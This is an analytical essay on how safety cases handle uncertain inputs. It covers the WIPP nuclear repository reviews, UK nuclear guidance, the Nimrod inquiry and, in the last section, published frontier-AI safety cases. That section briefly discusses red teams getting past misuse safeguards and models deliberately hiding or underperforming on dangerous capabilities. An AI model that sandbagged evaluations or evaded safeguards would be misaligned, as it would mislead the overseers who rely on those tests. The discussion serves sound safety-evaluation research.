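In the 2014 review, SEN4 kept DOE's assumptions about open rooms and barriers, so it left out the changes made in SEN2 and SEN3. EPA stated that the four studies did not address all the technical issues it had found.

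A rough estimate of the combined result is 0.58 units if SEN3's increase is added to SEN4's result, or 0.62 if SEN4's result is raised by SEN3's 15 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because contaminated brine needs both pressure and liquid to reach the surface. SEN3 raised the pressure, and SEN4 made a borehole more likely to hit brine. The figure could also be lower, because the healed barriers in SEN3 restrict the flow of brine between waste areas. The combined result would have to be more than 18 times SEN4's to reach the limit, so the missing run probably would not have changed the decision. It would have shown whether the effects reinforced each other, and DOE had already set up both changes in separate runs.

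EPA acknowledged that using separate studies was a compromise. It wrote that it would prefer to evaluate a complete revised assessment next time.

### The same inputs in the 2019 application

DOE applied again in March 2019 and sent the calculations in December. EPA recertified the repository and announced the decision in a second notice, also titled *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022).

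DOE had revised the probability for brine pockets as EPA directed, so that dispute appears to have ended, but the one over plutonium continued. DOE still assumed an even split between the two forms, although EPA staff had reviewed the literature and concluded that conditions in the repository would overwhelmingly favour plutonium(III). EPA told DOE to assume plutonium(III) in future unless it could justify another assumption.

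DOE also made a change that lowered the result. Drillers plug the boreholes they abandon, and the model assumes that nothing escapes through a borehole with one continuous plug. DOE had previously counted the plugs in boreholes throughout the New Mexico part of the surrounding geological basin. In 2019 it counted only those in an area set aside for potash mining, where the rules require continuous plugs. This raised the probability of a continuous plug from 4 to 40 per cent.

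EPA found that the rules allow waivers where there is no potash worth mining, and DOE itself had concluded in 1996 that the repository was in such a place. DOE's new method also ignored several abandoned boreholes just outside the potash area but close to the repository. EPA told DOE to go back to the old method or get approval before using another one.

This time EPA did the reruns itself, using DOE's computer programs, instead of asking DOE for them. Few reviewers of a large safety case can do that, and it meant EPA did not have to negotiate over each run. DOE checked EPA's new solubility figures with a separate calculation. The table shows the average release at the 0.001 point in both reviews.

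| Calculation | EPA units (limit 10) |
| --- | --- |
| 2009 application | 0.72 |
| 2014 application | 0.261 |
| SEN3, closed rooms and healed barriers | 0.299 |
| SEN4, six changes together | 0.541 |
| 2019 application | 0.751 |
| 2019 with the old method for borehole plugs | 0.895 |
| 2019 with EPA's solubility figures | 1.186 |

The solubility run shows that an error in an input need not produce an equally large error in the result. EPA found wrong values in DOE's chemical database for EDTA, a compound that binds to metals and keeps them dissolved, which had made the calculated concentrations of dissolved plutonium(III) and similar elements about ten times too low. Correcting these values and an assumption about calcite raised the total release by 58 per cent. When EPA also corrected the figures for colloids, tiny particles that carry radioactive material through brine, the release at the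 0.1 point rose from 0.069 to 0.095 units, against a limit of 1.

At EPA's request, DOE added recent experiments to its estimate of how uncertain the solubilities were. EPA decided that the new estimate was unrealistically pessimistic and allowed DOE to keep the old one.

### When the design changed, so did the effect of the salt

The 2014 accident had made part of the repository unsafe to enter. DOE gave up one of its ten waste areas, Panel 9, and could not install the planned barriers in four others. This left more open space, the situation EPA had said would need another look.

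DOE was still studying how the salt closes, so it temporarily assumed that the empty tunnels would stay open for 10,000 years, and it ignored most of the benefit of the remaining barriers. EPA called this physically unrealistic but accepted the assumption because it compensated for uncertainty about the new layout. EPA then checked it by running a version in which the tunnels and the damaged rock around them closed at once, which gave lower releases.

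Closing the salt raised releases in SEN3 but lowered them in the 2019 design. The two tests did not close exactly the same spaces, but the main difference was that the 2019 model had no effective barriers between many of the waste areas, which were connected by open tunnels. EPA found that releases of contaminated brine depended strongly on how well each area was isolated. An operator who had concluded from the 2014 studies that closure hardly mattered, or that assuming open rooms was slightly optimistic, would have been wrong about the new design. A sensitivity study therefore needs to be repeated when the system changes, even if the input it tests has not.

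The reversal also affects whether EPA finally tested all the disputed inputs together. Its last run combined its changes to the geology and the chemistry, and releases stayed below both limits. The brine-pocket probability was already in DOE's base case. But EPA kept DOE's open tunnels, reasoning that they gave higher releases and so made the combined result conservative. That choice is reasonable, and the run comes much closer to a full test than anything in the 2014 review. However, EPA had compared open and closed tunnels without its other changes. The effect of closure had already changed direction once, so one more run with closed tunnels and EPA's chemistry would have been worthwhile.

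EPA again recertified the repository without a complete revised assessment, and told DOE not to use the 2019 calculations as a new baseline without first correcting them. DOE has now passed two reviews in a row with a base case that EPA would not accept as the starting point for the next review. Because the sensitivity studies showed that the repository met the limits, EPA and DOE were able to put off agreeing on a model.

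### Objections from outside

EPA put DOE's applications, its own questions and DOE's answers in a public docket, and held meetings for people in New Mexico. It received 17 sets of written comments on the 2014 application and 11 substantial comments on the 2019 one.

One commenter objected to DOE's method for brine pockets and asked EPA to fix the probability at 60 per cent. EPA agreed that DOE's method was flawed but thought 60 per cent unnecessary, because that had been the top of the old range and newer drilling records also deserved some weight. EPA's published reply does not include a run at 60 per cent, which would have shown the commenter whether the remaining disagreement mattered.

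Another commenter argued that waste from Argonne National Laboratory contained spent nuclear fuel, which the law bans from the repository. DOE replied that the waste was debris from research on pieces of fuel rods, that it did not count as spent fuel, and that separating it would be impractical and would expose workers to more radiation. EPA found DOE's reading arguable but did not rule on it. EPA thought recertification did not depend on the answer, because the current disposal rules do not expressly address putting spent fuel in the repository. A sensitivity study could not have answered this objection, because it was about what the law allows in the repository.

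New Mexico had a limited part in these decisions. The state issues a separate permit for hazardous waste at the site, and staff from its Environment Department attended EPA's meetings as observers. Courts cannot review recertification, so a critic who finds EPA's answer unconvincing can do little except raise the point again at the next application.

### The next application

That application will come later than the original schedule required. EPA (2023) revised its guidance so that DOE's five years run from the date EPA last declared an application complete. EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification*, last updated on 29 September 2026, gives 26 November 2026 as the new deadline, more than seven and a half years after the previous application. EPA agreed to the delay partly to give DOE more time for experiments and unresolved issues.

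Meanwhile the repository has kept changing. DOE has added six tonnes of surplus plutonium to the waste it plans to bury. In July 2025, EPA approved two new waste areas to replace lost space, after finding that the repository would still meet the limits.

The argument about plutonium continues. EPA's *WIPP News* describes two inspections, in 2024 and 2025, of experiments that Los Alamos National Laboratory is running for DOE to find out which form of plutonium will dominate. EPA will not accept results from experiments with magnetite, a form of iron oxide, because they do not match the agreed description of repository conditions. It has also ruled out earlier experiments with iron metal because the records were inadequate. It may accept later ones if Los Alamos can answer its questions about radiation levels and the ratio of plutonium to iron.

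## How other operators respond, and what reviews of their analyses find

DOE answered most of EPA's requests about the New Mexico repository by rerunning its model. An operator can also respond to such a request by replacing the doubtful input with a deliberately pessimistic value, arguing that the input doesn't affect the decision, changing the plant or its operating limits, or disputing the request. Any of these can be a good answer or a way to avoid the question.

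*Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015, reissued 2020), an advisory guide from the Safety Case Forum, describes how Britain's nuclear operators choose. The Forum brings together representatives of the country's nuclear site licensees, and the regulator, ONR, attends its meetings. The guide's examples come from real plants, but the Forum does not name the plants or record what ONR thought of the answers.

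### Rerunning, bounding and redesigning

One of the Forum's examples is a fan-cooled store for packages of self-heating radioactive material. Safety assessors asked specialists whether the packages would overheat and leak if the fans failed. Four weeks later the specialists replied that they could not prove a leak was impossible, so the assessors assumed one would happen.

After several more weeks of analysis, the store could meet its criteria only with an extra fan on a separate electricity supply, a backup generator, strict operating instructions and a yearly emergency drill. Nobody went back to the specialists until then. They had spent little time on the question, had left out heat conduction and had assumed that nobody would get the fans working again. A fuller calculation showed that no release could reasonably occur. Running the analysis at the start, once with a release and once without,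 would have shown how much depended on the specialists' answer.

The Forum also considers a milder version, in which a release would do little harm and the store would meet its criteria anyway. The operator then doesn't need the specialists to settle the question, because neither answer would change the decision. This is a legitimate way to argue that an input does not matter, if the operator has run the analysis with the bad answer. The operator also needs to repeat the argument when the plant changes, as the salt in New Mexico showed.

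Sometimes an operator cannot find out the true value and has to use a bound. Another store held old waste drums with hardly any records. One drum leaked, and a sample of the leak contained uranium but no plutonium. A scanner had indicated plutonium in all the drums, including that one, possibly because the uranium interfered with its readings. A gram of plutonium inside the body gives roughly the same dose as a tonne of uranium. Sampling the other drums would have meant moving them across the site, which carried its own risks. The Forum thinks the operator could reasonably assume uranium in the drum that leaked, but had to assume plutonium in the rest. Raising this input by 10 per cent could not have tested it, because the doubt was about which metal the drums contained.

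Changing the plant can be a mistake if the analysis behind the change is too pessimistic. At one plant, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, so the operator fitted an interlock to keep people out whenever fuel was there. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The radiation was too weak to trigger the interlock, which was working correctly.

At another plant, designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. In use, the liquid got too cold, so the operators shut off two of the coils. Reviewers later noticed that a disused coil could leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would flow out past the shielding when someone reopened the coil. The operator withdrew the instruction for reopening coils before this happened. The extra cooling had created a fault that a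 smaller system would not have had.

Operators can also change the limits on what the plant does. If a safety case covers an activity that has stopped, the Forum suggests banning the activity instead of analysing it, and requiring a new safety case before anyone restarts it. This removes all of the activity's uncertain inputs from the analysis for as long as the ban holds.

An operator that disputes a request can still rerun the analysis. Sandia thought EPA's figure for the empty space in the salt was wrong, but agreed to test whether the difference affected releases. A rerun usually takes less work than settling who is right, and it gives the regulator a result to check.

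### How pessimistic inputs multiply

The Forum thinks many British safety cases are too pessimistic, mainly because analysts combine several conservative assumptions without noticing the effect. A worker's dose from an airborne release depends on how much material is present, what fraction escapes and what fraction of that gets through the filters. If the analyst sets each of these ten times higher than the best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times higher.

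How unrealistic that is depends on how the inputs vary. Dose calculations multiply their inputs, so analysts often give each input a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. Suppose that each input has a 1 in 20 chance of being at least ten times its median, and that the inputs vary independently. The logarithms add up, but their combined spread grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. With n inputs, the dose that accidents exceed one time in twenty (the 95th percentile) is

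10^√n times the median dose.

For three inputs, this is about 54. The analyst who combined three pessimistic values got 1,000, a dose that only about one accident in 450 would exceed.

The Forum recommends using pessimistic values, at about the 95th percentile, for two inputs and averages for the rest. In this example the average of an input is about 2.7 times its median, because a few very high values raise it. The rule gives 10 × 10 × 2.7, or about 270 times the median dose, which is still five times the 95th percentile. With ten inputs whose 95th percentiles are only twice their medians, it gives 8.1 times the median, below the true 95th percentile of 9.0 times the median. It is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the operator would have to check how much margin it leaves in a given case.

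These calculations all assume that the inputs go wrong independently. If a single mistake, such as misjudging what a drum contains, could make all three inputs ten times worse at once, 1,000 is a realistic figure and the smaller ones are too low.

The labels can also mislead. One licensee routinely calculated a worst-case dose and a best estimate, which differed by a factor of about 200 for material taken into the body. When the licensee reviewed the assumptions, it found that the "best estimate" contained many conservative values and was pessimistic enough to serve as the conservative figure.

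Sensitivity analysis is one of the Forum's remedies. An analyst can run a true best estimate beside the conservative case, and the difference between the results shows how much pessimism the conservative case contains. This is less than ONR's principles require, because comparing two runs does not show which input provides the margin, or how much worse any input could get before the plant fails.

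### Results just below the line

The Forum also gives data on the radioactivity of 10,000 consignments of waste. The most radioactive had about a hundred times the average. To show what this means for a safety case, the Forum compares a dose to a worker of 19 millisieverts (mSv) with one of 160 mSv. The operator normally has to treat an accident as a design basis fault if the dose is above 20 mSv. If the dose rises in proportion to the radioactivity, the doses across the whole range are as follows.

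| Value used for the waste | Radioactivity (gigabecquerels) | Dose to a worker (mSv) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 90th percentile | 2.0 | 11 |
| 99th percentile | 3.4 | 19 |
| Highest so far | 29 | 160 |

An operator who uses the 99th percentile can fairly call it conservative, since only one consignment in a hundred is worse. But the break-even value, about 3.6 gigabecquerels, is only 5 per cent above that percentile, and the worst consignment exceeds the threshold eightfold. A reviewer who saw only the figure of 19 would not know which percentile was used, how close the break-even value is, or how far the worst consignment exceeds the threshold.

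The Forum suggests treating the top 1 per cent of consignments as a separate case. If staff know which containers these are, they can protect them with an extra safety measure. If not, the analyst can assign this case a hundredth of the accident's overall frequency, because only one accident in a hundred would involve such a container. The case may then fall outside the design basis. This is sound as long as the operator shows how the consignments were split. Otherwise an analyst could keep dividing the waste into smaller groups until every group's accidents were too rare to need full analysis, although the total risk had not changed.

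When a calculated dose is between the 20 mSv threshold and 40 mSv, the Forum tells authors to search intensively for unnecessary pessimism. When a demonstrably conservative calculation gives 19 mSv, it tells them not to round up out of caution, because the real dose is more likely to be 1.9 or even 0.19 mSv. Each piece of advice is sensible alone, but together they encourage analysts to look hardest for errors when they dislike the result, so too many doses will end up just below 20 mSv.

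The Forum also asks authors to look for optimism, and gives a clear example. An author learned that a building had had two fires in ten years, argued that the operator had since dealt with their causes, and assumed one fire in 10,000 years. The record suggested one every five years, 2,000 times as often. Even if the operator had dealt with both causes, fires can start in other ways.

### Pessimism in place of disclosure

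An operator that uses pessimistic inputs may ask, with some reason, why it should show any reruns of its analysis. If a plant holds many sealed radioactive sources, for example, the analyst can assume they are all as strong as the strongest one. If the plant still passes, the safety case is short and a reviewer can check it quickly. That is useful when the government is complaining about the length of nuclear safety cases.

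A conservative assumption can cause trouble later, when something unexpected turns up and the operator says that the conservatism covers it. In the Forum's example, a conservative assumption gives a calculated dose of 60 mSv where the best estimate is 15 mSv. Suppose that inspectors later find three problems, each of which doubles the real dose. Each time, the operator can correctly reply that a margin of four covers a factor of two. But together the three problems multiply the dose by eight, which raises the best estimate to 120 mSv, twice the figure in the safety case. The Forum warns that operators do cite the same margin repeatedly until none is left. They could avoid this by keeping a running total of how much of the margin each discovery has used.

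An analysis that is pessimistic in some parts but not in others can also make the wrong risk look largest. And an assumption can be pessimistic in one respect and optimistic in another, as DOE's assumption about open rooms was.

Conservative inputs can reasonably replace a full set of reruns if the plant passes with all of them at once, analysts know whether a higher or lower value of each is worse, and the safety case gives the size of each margin. Operators often cannot meet the last condition. The Forum admits that analysts usually choose conservative values for the fraction of material that escapes and the fraction that filters remove, without knowing how conservative they are. For such inputs, the operator should at least show a best-estimate run and say where it has no best estimate.

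### How well analysts do sensitivity studies

Analysts who do carry out sensitivity studies often do them badly, at least in academic journals. For *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues searched a database of journal articles from 2012 to 2017 for papers on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. They found about 6,000 and took the 20 most cited from each of 19 fields. After removing duplicates, they read 324 papers and discarded 44 that contained no real analysis or varied only one input.

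Of the remaining 280 papers, 34 per cent changed one input at a time and 41 per cent changed inputs together. In the other 25 per cent, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. So about 45 per cent of the papers with a clear method used one-at-a-time analysis. Saltelli and colleagues estimated that 42 per cent failed to explore the inputs properly.

One-at-a-time analysis is fully adequate only for a linear model, in which each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Of the papers, 7 per cent clearly used a linear model and 61 per cent clearly did not. More than 70 per cent of the immunology and microbiology papers changed inputs together, compared with about half in engineering and a tenth in pharmacology and toxicology.

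Of the 280 papers, 24 contained only an uncertainty analysis, which some of them called a sensitivity analysis. A regulator who asks for either analysis without defining it may therefore receive the other.

These figures, which Saltelli and colleagues got by reading the papers, are bad but much less alarming than an earlier one. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) reported Saltelli's view that 96 per cent of published analyses were erroneous. Saltelli and colleagues also ran an automated search for known methods in a much larger set of papers. It suggested that good practice was even rarer, but such a search misses simple methods, such as plotting the results of random runs against each input.

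None of this evidence measures safety cases directly. Saltelli and colleagues chose highly cited papers because they expected them to be at least as good as the average in their field, and no regulator could send these papers back. Safety cases may get more or less scrutiny than these papers, and most are not public. "False" is also too strong a word for one-at-a-time studies that one extra run at the worst combination of inputs would fix.

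*The future of sensitivity analysis*, a later position paper by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, including Saltelli, notes that some guidelines now treat sensitivity analysis as a requirement of good modelling. It does not repeat the count of published papers, so it cannot show whether practice has improved since.

Saltelli and colleagues offer several explanations for poor practice, including weak training in statistics and the habit of copying influential papers. Another is that changing many inputs at once makes models crash more often, although it is a good way to expose programming errors. The explanation that matters most for safety cases is that an honest study can produce an inconveniently wide range of results, so modellers may narrow their input ranges until the results look better.

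Saltelli and colleagues observe that in disputes over new regulation, companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty, because doubt about a hazard delays the rules. An operator writing a safety case has an incentive to understate it, because the operator has to show that the plant is safe and doubt can delay approval. A reviewer should therefore worry more about ranges that are too narrow than ranges that are too wide.

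### The Nimrod safety case

Analysts can also start from the conclusion without meaning to deceive anyone. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after leaked fuel met an exposed hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009, and later discussed its lessons in a speech to the nuclear industry. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained that the contractors who wrote the aircraft's safety case had declared it safe and missed obvious risks.

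The Nimrod Review traced this failure largely to the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to record what they thought they already knew. A requirement for sensitivity studies would not have been enough to correct this, because rerunning an analysis cannot add a danger that its authors have missed. Authors who are sure of the answer also have little reason to pick the reruns most likely to change it, so someone who doubted the aircraft's safety would have had to choose them.

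### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the Nimrod case shows a general weakness. She advised the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were urging the country to adopt safety cases, and she ended up arguing against them. She examined the subject at length in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her objections in an email discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014).

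Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept evidence for what one already believes. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. She thinks reviewers have the same bias, so having someone check the argument does not remove it. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she also describes a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

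She also doubts that regulators can judge every kind of argument an operator might choose. A European regulator told her that he needed probabilistic assessments because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. She asked how his staff could tell whether an assessment was right if they did not understand the design, and he had no answer. Sensitivity studies would help such a regulator a little by showing his staff which assumptions the result depended on, so that they could look for an expert on those. They would still have to trust that the model contained the right assumptions.

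Peter Wilkinson, the Australian offshore-safety official, reviewed Leveson's 2011 paper. He had worked on Britain's offshore safety case rules at HSE, so he was partly defending his own work. He accepted that confirmation bias is important and said this is why Britain and Australia put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He thought Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod case, which he considered a seriously flawed version of the safety case approach.

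Wilkinson's answer depends on having a strong regulator, and Leveson's figures suggest how many staff that requires. Norway had about 100 specialists checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or about 58 installations each. Wilkinson's view of Britain and Leveson's view of what would have happened in the United States may therefore both be right.

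Leveson and Wilkinson also disagreed about the accident record. Leveson claimed in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson pointed out that she gave no source and that North Sea data did not support her claim. But the data he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore rules took effect, so they cannot show whether the rules made a difference. By 2014 Leveson was warning that comparisons of accident rates between countries are unreliable, but she still noted that civil aviation has one of the best records and relies on detailed rules rather than safety cases.

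In a later message, Leveson argued that prescriptive rules avoid confirmation bias because an engineer who follows a required process does not choose what to show the regulator. This is a strong argument about the choice of evidence, but it does not cover the people who write the rules, who can be just as sure of themselves. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, replied that somebody still has to decide whether a rule suits the system, and that prescriptive regulation has no place to record that judgement. He believed that properly done safety cases should be at least as good as prescription, but he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, did them properly.

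Leveson's point about choice applies to sensitivity studies. If the regulator fixes the inputs, ranges and combinations before the operator runs the study, the operator cannot show only the favorable reruns. That gives a safety case some of the protection she sees in prescriptive regulation, without requiring the regulator to design the plant.

Not all the defenders see a bias to correct. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to the same mailing list reports having seen companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety case regulators, and noticing no systematic bias in how assessors handled it, though this is only one person's experience. By contrast, the abstract of Hobbs (2015), *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible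 to write.

Some of the strongest concessions come from people who develop safety case methods. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject the claim that engineers only write safety cases at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, since it consists mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. Wilkinson's best evidence, a 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra, was of this kind. It reported that writing a safety case had made some offshore companies examine their operations systematically for the first time.

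*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) goes further than Hawkins and his colleagues did in 2020. It lists confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and safety cases treated as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. Hawkins proposes a process in which engineers actively look for ways the system might be unsafe. Searching for break-even values fits that process well, because the analyst has to start from failure and work back to the input that would cause it.

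### The cases that inquiries never see

Nobody would have held a public inquiry into the Nimrod safety case if the aircraft had landed safely. Inquiries follow failures, so they can show how a danger went uncorrected because of a bad safety case, but not how often bad safety cases have that result.

Suppose half of 1,000 plants have poor safety cases, and the quality of the case has no effect on accidents. If ten plants have accidents, inquiries will find about five poor safety cases. Each report could describe real errors convincingly, and readers would still be wrong to conclude that the errors had made accidents more likely. To find out whether poor safety cases make accidents more likely, someone would also have to read the cases of plants that had no accident, preferably without knowing which plants had one. An investigator who knows which pipe started the fire will find it hard to judge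 how obvious the danger was beforehand.

The selection also leaves out successes. When the operator of the oil platform Wilkinson describes noticed the missing shutdown valves, no inquiry followed because there had been no accident. Wilkinson makes the same point about the whole offshore regime, where major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented one.

Experiments could avoid part of this problem. Rae suggested testing which kinds of error reviewers are good at finding, and whether telling them that a system is probably safe makes them find fewer errors. Researchers could test disclosure the same way, by planting errors in a safety case and giving the sensitivity studies to only half the reviewers.

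## How published AI safety cases treat uncertain inputs

Researchers have published several example safety cases for advanced AI, mostly for hypothetical systems. They disclose many of the uncertain inputs but seldom vary one to see whether the conclusion still holds. The most detailed model of AI-enabled harm reports how much each input affects its results, but it has no acceptance criterion to compare those results with.

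### The proposals of 2024

Two papers in 2024 did much to start this work. In the first, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: that its AI model is not capable enough to cause serious harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm (control), that the model would behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), and that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe (deference).

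The second, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), sketched an inability argument for the AI systems of the time. The argument listed dangerous capabilities as red lines and offered test results as evidence that the system had not crossed them. The paper did not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for systems in the near future.

An inability argument stops working once a model has the dangerous capability, and the developer then has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers both arguments. For the safeguards argument, a red team tries to bypass the safeguards. Google DeepMind notes that this shows how hard it is to access the dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

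### From a cyberattack to a test score

The first detailed template came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) showed how a developer could argue that deploying an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They set no numerical limit for "unacceptable" risk because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably.

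The argument first distinguishes conventional from novel cyberattacks. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each name an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" finds and exploits software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The danger is that AI help could make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer should test at least the easiest attacks, because an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

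Proxy tasks then stand in for the attack. In each task, a tester hides a string of characters in a computer system, and anyone who finds it has solved the task. One set of tasks covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. The developer chooses a threshold for each set based on how well people at each skill level perform. Evaluators then run the AI model on the tasks, with good enough tools and prompts to bring out its full ability. If the model scores below both thresholds, the developer concludes that it could not raise a non-expert to apprentice level, and therefore that this attack is not a concern.

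The developer cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it promises instead to watch for them after deployment, revise the safety case and take the AI model offline if necessary.

Goemans and colleagues list eight "defeaters", which are specific ways the case could fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the AI model does badly. The template also includes three assumptions with no evidence behind them. The first, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. The other two are open to doubt. One is that the choice of tasks and thresholds covers everything relevant about the tasks, and the other is that poor testing and deliberate underperformance are the only ways to underestimate an ability.

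The template contains no real scores, so there was nothing to rerun, but an invented result shows what a rerun could add. Suppose the threshold is 30 tasks out of 100 and the AI model solves 22. One defeater is that outsiders may have better tools than the evaluators know about. Another is that a hostile state may have better data for training the model to attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest a conservative threshold as the remedy for both. If each advantage raises the score by a fifth, either one alone brings it to about 26, still below the threshold, but both together bring it to about 32, above the threshold. The Safety Case Forum warned nuclear operators against using one margin to cover several problems in this way.

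Even a clear failure on proxy tasks may be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports an assessment of a Google DeepMind argument that an AI system lacked "stealth" and "situational awareness" at the levels relevant to deployment. These are roughly the abilities to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances. The results on the proxy tasks gave only weak support to the claims that the system lacked them.

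Failing a set of tasks is stronger evidence that an AI model lacks an ability if models with that ability rarely fail them. Suppose a reviewer is initially 50 per cent confident that a model lacks the ability, and that a model without it fails the tasks 95 per cent of the time. If a model with the ability would also fail 60 per cent of the time, a failure raises the reviewer's confidence only to 61 per cent. If a model with the ability would fail 10 per cent of the time, confidence rises to 90 per cent. A developer could state the failure rate for capable models in its safety case and vary it, but estimating it would require testing models already known to have the ability.

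### When every claim has to hold

The conclusion of an argument like this fails if any of its essential claims is false. If five claims are independent and each has a 0.9 probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is

0.9⁵ = 0.59.

If five independent claims each have a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is 0.95. The claims in a real safety case are seldom independent. Depending on how they are related, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 if each has a probability of 0.9, but only from 0.95 to 0.99 if each has a probability of 0.99.

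In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did this kind of calculation for a small part of the cyber template. They examined the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, in which reviewers check an argument's logic before putting numbers on it.

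That claim depends on three others. Monitoring must detect every novel attack within a day, staff must revise the safety case within five more days, and the developer must take the system offline within another day. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. They also gave probabilities to four side-claims, which justify the steps in the reasoning. Multiplying all seven figures gave 0.2. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. This gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

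These figures allow a quick sensitivity study. Complete confidence in the monitoring, the weakest of the three main claims, would raise the result only from 0.2 to about 0.33, so a developer that spent its whole budget on faster monitoring would still not have a convincing argument. Complete confidence in all three would raise it only to about 0.46, because the side-claims would still be doubtful.

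Barrett and colleagues also calculated that a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven components to be 95 per cent confident in the seven-day claim. They thought this break-even value would be extremely difficult to reach for any of the components. A full safety case has many more components, and with fifty, each would need 99.9 per cent.

They point out that the three main claims are not fully independent, because the same staff, budget and research may support all of them. Only multiplication assumes independence, though they say both methods do. Adding up the doubts gives a valid lower limit however the claims are related. Shared causes made an accident more likely in the valve plant, where either valve was enough to prevent one, but here they can make the whole argument more likely to hold, because every claim has to be true. Multiplying the probabilities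 of the three main claims gives 0.43, but the probability that all three are true could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.6.

To get the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see each other's reasons and then estimate again. They used language models in place of the experts and asked how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to prove correct. The estimates ranged from 62 to 73 per cent for seven of the defeaters. The eighth, that an AI model might hide its abilities even when evaluators train it to reveal them, was put at 19 per cent. If the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them was correct would be about 1 in 3,700. However, Barrett and colleagues expect that developers could deal with most of them with more work on the case.

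Ten runs of this procedure gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows only that the procedure is repeatable, though Barrett and colleagues count it in the procedure's favour. In the European benchmark exercises, the ranges analysts gave for their own estimates were also narrower than the spread between teams.

These numbers are more convincing when used to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters by how likely they are, how much they would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve them. Rough figures may be enough for that. This leaves open whether anyone can reach the confidence needed for the most serious harms.

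### A model of added harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. Because the developer cannot use an inability argument, it argues that safeguards such as training the assistant to refuse harmful requests, automatic filters and account bans keep the added risk below a threshold.

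The developer pays a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes. It adds extra time for each occasion when it would have banned the user's account. An "uplift model" then converts these times into risk. The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards change p(t), because a novice has to spend time evading them as well as doing the work. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

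Suppose that 100 novices a year each spend 100 days on an attempt. Without AI, 0.2 per cent of them succeed. An unprotected assistant would raise this to 1 per cent, and the chance of success grows in proportion to the useful work done. If novices lose an hour evading safeguards for every hour of useful work, they do half as much useful work and 0.5 per cent succeed. The assistant therefore adds 0.3 successes a year, which is below the example's limit of 0.4.

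| Input | Base case | Break-even value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts a year | 100 | 133 |
| Time lost to safeguards per hour of useful work | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Success rate without AI | 0.2 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

The last row shows that the assistant adds more harm if novices are less successful on their own than the developer thinks. A developer that deliberately overstates the baseline danger therefore makes its own product look safer, though it may believe it is being conservative. Any argument about added risk has this weakness, so a reviewer should ask for reruns with a lower baseline as well as a higher one.

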